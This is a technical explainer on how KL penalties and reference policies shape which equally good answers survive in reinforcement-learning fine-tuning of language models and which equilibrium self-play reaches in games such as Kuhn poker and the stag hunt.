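Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think the choice of divergence matters more. They argue that the field's focus on reverse KL has led it to neglect other divergences that could stop models losing performance when they get several attempts at a problem. The two positions are compatible if the choice affects the course of training more than the optimum. Under ordinary gradient updates, a forward penalty raises a response's softmax score at a rate of β[ρ(y) − π(y)]. If handshake proofs have almost vanished, this rate is still about 0.05β. Under a reverse penalty, the rate contains a factor of π(y), so it shrinks as the proof disappears. A forward penalty could therefore be better at restoring a rare answer, even though both optima give it the same odds.

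### Paying more for rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the exchange rate to build a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch, the program finds the good response z that is most likely under the reference policy, then replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β ln[ρ(z)/ρ(y)].

In the proof example, z is the induction proof, which keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the reward rises to 1.069 for the pairing proof and 1.248 for the handshake proof. These increases exactly offset the base model's unequal probabilities for the three proofs, so the optimum gives each a probability of one third. Incorrect proofs keep their original reward and the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy.

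In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had to generate 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. Under standard training, across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often while still getting the format right.

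The KL-regularised optimum doesn't fully explain the failures of standard training. It never gives a higher probability to the answer that was less likely under the base model, so any run that settled on 2 was not at the optimum. Sampling noise and the self-reinforcing updates described in the previous section probably contributed. MARA can still help with both, because it gives the rarer answer a higher reward throughout training.

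GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real conversations and tested it on creative questions.

| | Base model | GRPO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the training reward model | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.42 | 15.33 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Average number of distinct answers | 4.01 | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
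| Semantic diversity | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

The scores improved, but the evidence that ideas became more varied is mixed. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a sizeable gain. Semantic diversity, which measures differences in meaning, did not improve over GRPO and stayed below the base model's.

On a drug-design task, MARA generated 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT. At a stricter threshold, MARA generated 1,796 and REINVENT 1,614, but the results varied considerably between runs. MARA's molecules covered fewer structurally different groups at the lower threshold, 59 compared with 67 for REINVENT. MARA doesn't explicitly optimize for this broader kind of variety.

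One likely reason for the mixed results is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual good responses, whereas people care about ideas. With the numbers of wordings used earlier, MARA's optimal policy gives induction 90% of the time, as does the optimal policy under an entropy bonus on whole responses. With the anchor, the number of wordings doesn't affect how often the policy gives each idea. MARA loses this property because it cancels the base model's differences in probability among good responses.

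### Preference collapse

The base model's influence raises a different problem when people disagree about the best answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL anchor in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) introduces a bias even when the reward model is perfect. Earlier work had often blamed biased results on faults in the reward model. The paper introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases where training virtually disregards minority preferences.

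They use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of preferences, in which the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer tea to coffee. A perfect reward model scores tea higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. If the base model suggests coffee 90% of the time, training with β = 1 gives odds for tea of 1.5 × 1/9, so the model suggests tea 14% of the time. At β = 0.1 it suggests tea 87% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as β approaches zero. A β of about 0.156 would reproduce the 60% share, but another pair of drinks would need a different value.

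Xiao and colleagues aim for preference matching, where each response's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). They look for a term R(π) to add to the reward that would make this policy optimal. By the same reasoning that gave the softmax formula, r + R(π) + πR′(π) has to be the same for every response. For a matching policy, r equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this and solving the equation gives

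R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants don't affect the choice of policy, and the average of −ln π is entropy, so the answer is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1. Replacing KL with another divergence from the reference policy doesn't remove the bias.

The coefficient on the entropy bonus strongly affects how often the model gives each answer. If people split 51 to 49 between two answers, a coefficient of 1 reproduces that split. A coefficient of 0.001 raises the odds to the thousandth power, so the minority answer almost never appears. In the proof example, however, a coefficient of 1 would make the model give the mistaken proof 11% of the time. Xiao and colleagues intend preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

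Their first version also had trouble producing readable text. With preference matching, the small language model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344, which means that the next token was roughly as hard to predict as a random pick from 2,344 tokens. With a KL anchor, its perplexity was about 7. The larger Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.15 with preference matching and 5.48 with the anchor. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the trouble arises because nearly all possible texts are meaningless and the reward model doesn't reliably give them low scores. Shen later used the same imbalance between meaningless and meaningful texts to explain why entropy bonuses work poorly for language models.

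The practical version therefore applies the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch by generating pairs of responses and comparing the trained model's relative probabilities with those implied by the reward model. With β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the mismatch on Llama-2-7B fell from 2.23 under the standard KL anchor to 1.57. On OPT-1.3B, the largest reduction was from 1.16 to 0.68.

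The improvement had side effects. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and average length from 108 to 254 tokens. A bonus on the entropy of whole responses can reward padding. But the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the method did not simply make the model less predictable. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the theory, which concerns whole responses. No response of ordinary length has a probability near 0.3, so the threshold makes practical sense only for individual tokens.

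Differences in response length may also distort the measure of mismatch. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all of their combined probability, which they suspect was due to length. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so a long recommendation of tea can be far less likely than a short one. A lopsided split in probability between two responses therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglects a minority opinion.

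Jiang and colleagues later had the same problem with fluency, and they too restricted the bonus to tokens that already had high probability under the model. With this restriction, the choice again depends on some of the earlier model's preferences in both cases.

### Why the pull can remain without a penalty

Setting β to zero removes the reference policy from the objective, but training still starts from that policy and uses the model's own samples. Müller and Cayci's result for the natural gradient implies that a developer could remove the penalty and still get the same proofs in the same proportions.

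Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that something similar happens in practice. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Even without a KL term, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, at similar performance on the new task.

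To study this more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task from images of handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so a 6 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained a network on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing, using random labels of the right parity for the digits. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

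One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Both can reach perfect accuracy, but at different distances from the original network. If that network spreads its answers for an even digit evenly over the five correct labels, the KL divergence from it is ln 5, or 1.61, for "always 0" and ln 2.5, or 0.92, for an even choice between 0 and 4. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the correct parity, so it didn't force the network towards a particular one.

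On the digits, a curve based on the forward KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings. The reverse divergence did nearly as well, at 93%, but changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the forward divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the starting policy but did not find the closest acceptable one.

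Their more optimistic theorem treats training with rewards of 0 and 1 as alternating between keeping the correct samples from the current policy and fitting the model to them. Keeping the correct samples gives the information projection of the current policy onto the acceptable set. Under suitable conditions, repeating both steps leads to the acceptable policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting policy. In the proof example, one complete round already gives the 12 to 6 to 1 split.

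Actual training takes a small gradient step instead of a complete fit. The theorem covers incomplete fits only if their errors add up to a finite total. In the proof example, each fitting error is at least as large as the remaining rate of mistakes. Mei and colleagues proved that under ordinary softmax updates, this rate after t steps falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply to these updates and doesn't contradict the previous section's result that they drift towards "always A". Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that neural networks generally don't have the mathematical structure their theorem requires.

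*Anchored Policy Optimization*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, describes this drift as a loop. The paper argues that rewarding correct answers fixes the model on one strategy, and that penalising mistakes also strengthens whichever strategy already dominates.

### Is distance or fresh data the cause?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they question the explanation based on KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with supervised data from a larger Llama model. Results are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a small improvement.

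| Target task | Supervised: gain on target | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues then compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) to GRPO without one. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. They attribute the protection against forgetting to on-policy data, meaning responses the current model has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning on data regenerated at the start of each pass gave much of the same benefit.

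Shenfeld and colleagues agree that on-policy data matters. In their experiments on science questions, two methods that used it moved the model less than two that didn't, regardless of whether the method also learned from wrong answers. They think on-policy data limits forgetting by keeping the KL divergence small. Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments.

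In one comparison, Chen and colleagues generated responses once from the original model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those. For any prompt, this filtered distribution is the information projection of the original policy, so it should be close to ideal on Shenfeld and colleagues' account. Yet the models forgot a great deal. This may be because repeated training on a fixed, finite sample makes the model fit those particular texts and moves it away from the distribution they came from. If so, forgetting depends on how the model is trained towards the target distribution as well as on the target itself.

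Both studies measure damage to other abilities, not which of several correct answers remain on the new task, so their evidence about tie-breaking is indirect. Chen and colleagues' comparison does show that removing the explicit penalty often has little effect on how much the model retains.

### The same penalty can have different effects

When developers do use an anchor, the number they report for β doesn't fully specify it. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. With q = ρ/π for a sampled token, they are

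K1 = −ln q and K3 = q − 1 − ln q.

Both have the correct average value, and K3 usually varies less between samples. But training depends on the gradient, the direction in which the program changes the model. The gradient also depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the program adds it to the loss, automatic differentiation includes how changing the model affects each estimate but leaves out how it affects which tokens the model samples.

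| Estimator and position | Gradient when training on fresh samples | Result in language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Averages to zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

The second row is the most surprising because the anchor adds noise but no average pull towards the reference policy. The gradient of K1 is the gradient of ln π, whose average under π is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. When Shah and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training became unstable at several values of β.

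For a single choice, using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise note that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by accident. Three developers could all report β = 0.1 while one uses a reverse anchor, another uses something close to a forward anchor, and the third has no effective anchor. In the proof example, the optima for the first two have the same odds among correct proofs but very different rates of mistakes. Without an effective anchor, the starting point and the learning rule determine the outcome.

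Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward also gave better results, both on mathematics and on science subjects outside the training task. This advantage applies to fresh samples. Many faster training systems use samples from an older copy of the model. None of the four combinations gives the exact gradient in that case, though an anchor can still help stabilise training.

### What published recipes do with the anchor

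Research recipes from 2025 and 2026 range from strong anchors to none. According to Shah and colleagues, the older approach to human feedback subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO popularized putting it in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested coefficients as high as 1. GX-Chen and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.1 in their number task. Chen and colleagues compared 0.05 with zero, and Shenfeld and colleagues left the penalty out of all their language-model runs. These are academic experiments, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the settings used for the largest commercial systems.

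Some newer methods keep the anchor but change which behavior it preserves. *SAGE* (ICML 2026) observes that a KL penalty can concentrate learning on the strategies a model already uses most. But removing the penalty can let the model exploit flaws in the reward, so *SAGE* instead reshapes the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty during its reasoning.

Another option is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. At the exact optimum, this would leave the odds among tied answers unchanged, because each new reference policy would have the same odds as the last. But if sampling noise has already reduced the share of proofs that use handshakes from one in twenty to one in a thousand, the new reference policy anchors the model to the lower share.

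## Which equilibrium does self-play reach when all have the same value?

Some programs that learn games through self-play also replace the reference policy with the current one as a standard step. In self-play, one program controls both players and improves each player's strategy against the other's. If a game has many equilibria, the reference can affect which one the program reaches. Two-player zero-sum games are useful for studying this effect because all their equilibria have the same value.

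Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player then bets another chip or checks, which means passing. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

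A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack can win only if the other player folds. Let b be the probability that the first player makes this bet. For every b from 0 to 1/3, there is an equilibrium in which the first player bets the king with probability 3b, always checks the queen, and calls a later bet with the queen with probability 1/3 + b. The first player's bets then come from the king three times out of four. A second player with the queen loses one chip on average whether they call (2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4) or fold, so they can't gain by switching. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, and the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against it at every value of b.

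The equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, so any mixture of two members is also a member. A strategy belongs to an equilibrium exactly when it guarantees the player at least the game's value against every opponent. If a player flips a coin before each hand to choose between two such strategies, the player's average payoff is the average of two numbers that are both at least the value, so the mixture gives the same guarantee. In Kuhn poker, flipping a fair coin between the strategies with b = 0 and b = 1/3 is the same as playing b = 1/6. The robots' game lacks this property, because a robot that flips a fair coin between the crate and the boxes isn't playing its part in any equilibrium.

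*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that maximising entropy over such a set always selects a single equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium with the highest average entropy across the players' decisions has b = 0.201.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to the best response while the other player's strategy stays the same:

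[max u(π₁′, π₂) − V] + [V − min u(π₁, π₂′)].

Here u is the first player's average payoff and V is the game's value. The maximum is over the first player's possible strategies π₁′, and the minimum is over the second player's. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. For example, suppose the first player follows the b = 1/3 strategy but never bluffs. The second player can then fold the queen to every bet and win 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of 1/18. If the second player is currently using its equilibrium strategy, exploitability is 1/18, or about 0.056.

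### Learning with a fixed or a moving reference

Simple self-play often goes round in circles. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads too often, the second shifts towards tails, the first follows, and the second then shifts back to heads. Magnetic mirror descent dampens this cycle by pulling each strategy towards a reference ρ. At each decision, the new probability of action a is

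π_new(a) ∝ [π(a) exp(η q(a))]^c × ρ(a)^(1−c), with c = 1/(1 + ηβ).

Here q(a) is the average payoff of action a against the opponent's current strategy, η is the step size and β is the strength of the anchor. With η = 1 and β = 0.5, c is 2/3.

If the reference stays fixed and the process converges, the result satisfies π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(q(a)/β). This is the formula for a single model with a KL anchor, except that q now depends on the opponent. The result usually isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the anchor leaves some probability on worse actions. Reducing β shrinks this error but also weakens the damping.

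Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego-playing program DeepNash, avoids the trade-off by using a moving reference. It holds the reference fixed for a number of updates, replaces it with the current strategy and repeats. When this process converges, the strategy equals the reference, so π(a) ∝ π(a) exp(q(a)/β). This is possible only if all the actions in use have the same payoff, as they must in a Nash equilibrium.

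Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) deals with the cycling differently, by averaging the strategies from the whole run. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did, and it plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. The strategies may keep cycling, but their average approaches an equilibrium, so developers use the average. CFR+, the variant used to solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em in 2015, raises negative totals to zero after every update and gives later strategies more weight in the average.

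### Six solvers on the same games

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, June 2026) tested whether these methods reach different equilibria. It compared CFR, CFR+, R-NaD, magnetic mirror descent with a weak fixed anchor, multiplicative weights (the same update without an anchor), and fictitious play (which averages best responses). All six started from uniform strategies and used exact payoffs, with no sampling. A run counted as converged if its exploitability was below 0.02.

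Two of the six games add safe actions to matching pennies. A safe action earns the first player the game's value, here zero, whatever the opponent does. A third game gives the second player two identical actions. In the fourth, the skewed game, the first player has two risky actions and a safe one. The first risky action earns 3 or −1 and the second earns −1 or 1, depending on the opponent's choice, while the safe action earns 1/3. At equilibrium, the first player takes the second risky action twice as often as the first and can play safe any share of the time. The fifth game has a two-dimensional set of equilibria, and the sixth is Kuhn poker.

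| Game and measured probability | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennies, one safe action: playing safe | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Pennies, two safe actions: playing safe | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Duplicated action: first copy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.504 |
| Skewed game: first risky action | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
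| Two-dimensional set: first action | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker: bluffing with the jack | 0.201 | 0.180 | no convergence | 0.068 | 0.203 |

The agreement in the first three games is weak evidence. In both pennies games, the uniform starting point is already the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so most solvers had nothing to learn. These were also the only two games in which multiplicative weights and the weak fixed anchor converged. In the third game, the two copies earn the same payoffs and start with the same probability, so any rule that treats them alike will keep their probabilities equal.

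The other games are more informative. In the skewed game, CFR+ played safe about half as often as R-NaD, and fictitious play almost never did. Between 2,000 and 200,000 iterations, CFR+'s distance from the maximum-entropy equilibrium rose from 0.272 to 0.283, even as its exploitability fell.

Leal then generated 180 random games, each with two risky actions and one to three safe ones. R-NaD converged in all of them once Leal adjusted its step size to the range of payoffs. With a fixed step size of 1, it failed in about half. CFR+ converged in 162 games. In all 162, R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium, with a median error of 0.0002 in the measured probability. CFR+ had lower entropy than R-NaD in 94% of these games, and its entropy was 0.121 lower on average across all 162. Since no equilibrium can exceed the maximum entropy, this difference shows only that CFR+ reached a different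 equilibrium.

### Why the reference decides

For games with a single simultaneous move, a short calculation explains R-NaD's choice. Suppose the starting strategy is also the first reference, ρ. Each update adds multiples of the payoffs to the logarithms of the probabilities, and resetting the reference preserves this form. The final strategy therefore satisfies

ln π(a) = ln ρ(a) + Σ w_j M(a, j) + constant,

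where M(a, j) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's action j, and the weights w_j depend on the course of training. Let π′ be any other equilibrium strategy for the same player. If the opponent uses every action in some equilibrium, π and π′ must earn the same average payoff against each j. The sum in the formula then has the same average under both strategies, which gives

KL(π′‖ρ) = KL(π′‖π) + KL(π‖ρ).

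Since KL(π′‖π) is positive, π is closer to ρ than any other equilibrium strategy. So if R-NaD converges to an equilibrium that uses all the player's actions, that equilibrium is the information projection of the reference. With a uniform reference, it is also the equilibrium with maximum entropy.

The calculation doesn't cover Kuhn poker, where an update also depends on how often play reaches each decision, and that frequency changes during training. Leal's claim that R-NaD reaches the information projection in such games is a conjecture. The closest theorem, in *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026), concerns one-shot games with a population so large that no individual affects the whole. It shows that as a KL penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the equilibrium closest to the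 reference, if there is a single closest one at a finite distance. However, the theorem assumes a fixed reference, and R-NaD's reference moves.

One of Leal's results contradicts the common explanation that CFR drifts towards the edge of the equilibrium set because it gives no probability to actions with negative regret. Leal replaced this rule with a softmax, which gives every action some probability, and kept the averaging. In the skewed game, the probability of the first risky action then rose from 0.293 to 0.334, further from the maximum-entropy value of 0.218. The calculation above suggests that averaging is part of the reason, because each strategy along the way has the logarithmic form but an average of such strategies usually doesn't. This doesn't explain why the averages end up so close to the edge, and Leal leaves the cause open.

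The other explanation is that R-NaD favours high entropy wherever it starts. When Leal biased the first reference towards or away from betting in Kuhn poker, the final bluffing rate ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and every result was an exact equilibrium. For moderate biases, the bluffing rate moved in the direction the information projection predicts. At the extremes, the actual rate fell while the predicted rate kept rising.

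### The small gap in Kuhn poker

Even with a uniform reference, R-NaD bluffed with probability 0.180 in Kuhn poker, not 0.201. It still had 99.7% of the maximum entropy. Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, a paper from July, attributes the gap to a small shortfall in entropy that looks larger because entropy changes little near its peak. If δ is the shortfall and κ is the curvature of the entropy graph at its peak, then

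gap ≈ √(2δ/κ).

For Kuhn poker, δ is 0.00083 and κ is about 4.0, which gives 0.0204. The measured gap was 0.0205.

This close match isn't evidence about the cause, because the formula describes any smooth peak. Every equilibrium close to the maximum satisfies it, however the program got there. Weakening the anchor gives better evidence. As its strength fell from 0.80 to 0.18, the gap shrank from 0.0222 to 0.0115, while play remained at an exact equilibrium. At a strength of 0.10, the strategies began to cycle and exploitability rose to 0.113. The trend suggests that the gap would vanish with an extremely weak anchor, but the instability prevented Leal from testing this.

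The size of the gap also depends on the definition of "closest". The figure of 0.201 comes from weighting all decisions in the game equally. If the KL divergence instead weights decisions by how often play reaches them, the equilibrium closest to uniform has a bluffing rate of 0.216, which is further from R-NaD's result.

### Asking for a particular equilibrium

If the reference determines the outcome, a developer can use it to choose an equilibrium. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this in September on Kuhn poker and four single-move games by setting the first reference at the requested equilibrium and running R-NaD as usual. Across nine requests per game, the result differed from the request by 0.007 on average, and the median exploitability was below 0.0001.

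The first reference policy also affected which equilibrium self-play reached when R-NaD replaced the reference every ten updates. In Kuhn poker, first references with bluffing rates of 0.03 and 0.30 led to final rates of 0.069 and 0.318.

Leal tested the effects of the reference and the starting strategy in Kuhn poker by giving them different bluffing rates. Starting at 0.05 with a reference at 0.30 led to a rate of 0.300, and swapping the two led to 0.050. The starting strategy had so little effect because each update multiplies the old strategy's weight in the log-probabilities by c. When c is 2/3, 60 updates reduce the starting strategy's direct weight to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the reference moves after only a few updates, however, it can carry over part of the starting strategy. Leal doesn't say whether the reference moved in this test. In the July paper, ten random starting strategies led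 to bluffing rates from 0.057 to 0.258. The two results are compatible if each random strategy also served as the first reference.

Steering sometimes failed. The skewed game accounted for about four-fifths of the total average error. A request for 0.32, close to the upper limit of 1/3, led to about 0.186, and a request for 0.28 led to about 0.196. Both results were equilibria, but not the requested ones. The information projection doesn't predict this failure, since an equilibrium used as a reference is always closest to itself. The game with a two-dimensional set had the same problem. Its median error over 21 requests was 0.0005, but the average error for six requests near one boundary was 0.139.

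Large steps caused a less obvious failure, which a developer would miss by checking only exploitability in a single run. With a step size of 1, R-NaD reached very low exploitability in the pennies game with one safe action, but the amount of safe play varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With a step size of 0.25, every run matched the maximum-entropy equilibrium to three decimal places.

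The method also requires the developer to know the desired equilibrium in advance. When Leal used a fixed reference that wasn't an equilibrium, exploitability in Kuhn poker ranged from 0.085 to 0.25 across the settings, compared with the second player's entire advantage of 0.056. A moving reference removes most of this exploitability but makes the outcome harder to predict. In one test, Leal used a first reference that was generally tilted towards caution. The closest equilibrium had a bluffing rate of 0.029, but R-NaD reached a rate of 0.115.

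All three papers are by one author, Leal, and use tiny games with exact payoffs. Kuhn poker is the only game with several moves. In the September study, two very small neural networks followed the reference about as well as a table of separate probabilities did, although the network with an attention mechanism varied more between runs. Leal didn't test sampling or much larger networks, both of which large games require.

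### When the choice affects the score

Since every equilibrium guarantees the same value, the choice of equilibrium affects the score only when the opponent makes mistakes. In the June study, Leal tested the strategies from R-NaD and CFR+ against opponents who folded or called too often. The largest difference in score was 0.0181 chips per hand in Kuhn poker and between 0.0032 and 0.0078 in the single-move games.

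In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's strategy did at least as well as CFR+'s against all 25 flawed opponents. In two single-move games, CFR+'s strategy did better against 17 of 25. Leal concludes that the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives better protection in Kuhn poker, but this depends on the opponent's mistakes. The table gives the first player's extra winnings per hand when an otherwise perfect second player always makes one particular mistake.

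| Second player's mistake | b = 0.068 (CFR+) | b = 0.180 (R-NaD) | b = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a bet with the jack | 0.034 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| Betting the queen after a check | 0.133 | 0.077 | 0 |

The first mistake loses more when the first player often bets the king, and the second mistake loses more when the first player often checks it. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is not the best choice against an opponent who makes either mistake. Leal is more cautious in the September paper, arguing that the choice of equilibrium matters against particular flawed opponents but that maximum entropy has no special status in the worst case.

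### What happens when an action has a copy

One argument for the maximum-entropy equilibrium is that adding copies of an action makes no difference. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) uses this argument to support Nash averaging, which rates AI agents from their results against each other. Each side in a zero-sum game picks an agent, and an agent's rating is its average payoff against the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In the paper's example, three agents beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each has probability 1/3. Adding a copy of the third agent gives the two copies probability 1/6 each, so their total is still 1/3.

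But the original game in this example has only one equilibrium, which fixes the total. The pennies games have more than one, so the total can change. With one safe action, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives heads, tails and safe a probability of 1/3 each. With a second copy of the safe action, all four actions have probability 1/4, so the total probability of playing safe rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With ten copies it would be 5/6. In Leal's experiments, R-NaD with a uniform reference reproduced the 1/3 and 1/2 totals. Under an entropy bonus, extra wordings of a proof likewise raise its total probability.

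Balduzzi and colleagues prove that splitting an action's probability among its copies gives an equilibrium of the larger game, but not that this equilibrium has the most entropy. In the pennies game, another equilibrium has more.

The claim fails for ratings as well as probabilities. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the property as a requirement that adding a copy leave every rating unchanged, and describes Nash averaging as having this property in zero-sum games. A small change to the pennies game gives a counterexample. Suppose the second player gets a third action, which loses 1 against heads or tails and 2 against safe. The second player never uses it in equilibrium, but it still has a rating. With one safe action, its rating is −(1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about −1.33. With two identical safe actions, it is −(1/4 + 1/4 + 2 × 1/2), or −1.5.

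*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) also accepts the claim for zero-sum games, but shows that ordinary entropy favours copied actions in more general games. It proposes affinity entropy, which treats actions with the same payoffs as one action. In the pennies game, this would keep the total probability of playing safe at 1/3 however many copies there are. A developer using R-NaD could get the same result with a reference policy that gives heads and tails 1/3 each and the two safe copies 1/6 each. Both methods depend on what counts as a copy. Liu and colleagues measure similarity by payoffs alone, so two actions that earn the same against every opponent count as copies even if they differ in ways that people care about.

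## When do learning agents settle for the safe equilibrium instead of the best one?

The warehouse robots' choice between the crate and the boxes is a version of the stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters must each decide, without talking, whether to hunt stag (the crate) or hare (the boxes). As with the robots, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone.

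As with the robots, the hunters can settle on both hunting stag or both hunting hare. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 3/4. The third equilibrium, in which both hunt stag with probability 3/4, is unstable because any small change in either hunter's belief makes one action better than the other.

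Game theorists compare the other two equilibria in two ways. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does. A risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one when players are unsure what the others will do. With two players and two actions each, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' deviation losses, where a deviation loss is what a player would lose by switching alone.

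| | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each hunter | 4 | 3 |
| Loss from switching alone | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Product of the two losses | 1 | 9 |
| Confidence in the other hunter needed | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant. When the two players have the same payoffs, as here, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more on average against a partner who flips a fair coin to choose. Against that partner, stag earns an average of 2 and hare an average of 3.

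### The case for each criterion

The argument for payoff dominance is that the hunters already agree on what they want. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) describe a version based on Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, in which the hunters know they would agree to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational as a group, even though each hunter decides separately.

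They also doubt that the payoff-dominant choice is always the intuitive one. Suppose you can accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but costs you $90,000 if that person declines. You both do best if you both accept, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% sure that the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

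Harsanyi and Selten's argument for risk dominance starts with an outside observer who knows that the solution is either stag or hare but doesn't know how confident the hunters are in each other. The observer treats every level of confidence between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Since a hunter needs a confidence above 3/4 to choose stag, the observer predicts stag with probability 1/4. If the hunters then adopt this prediction as their own belief, stag has an expected payoff of 1 and hare has a payoff of 3, so both choose hare.

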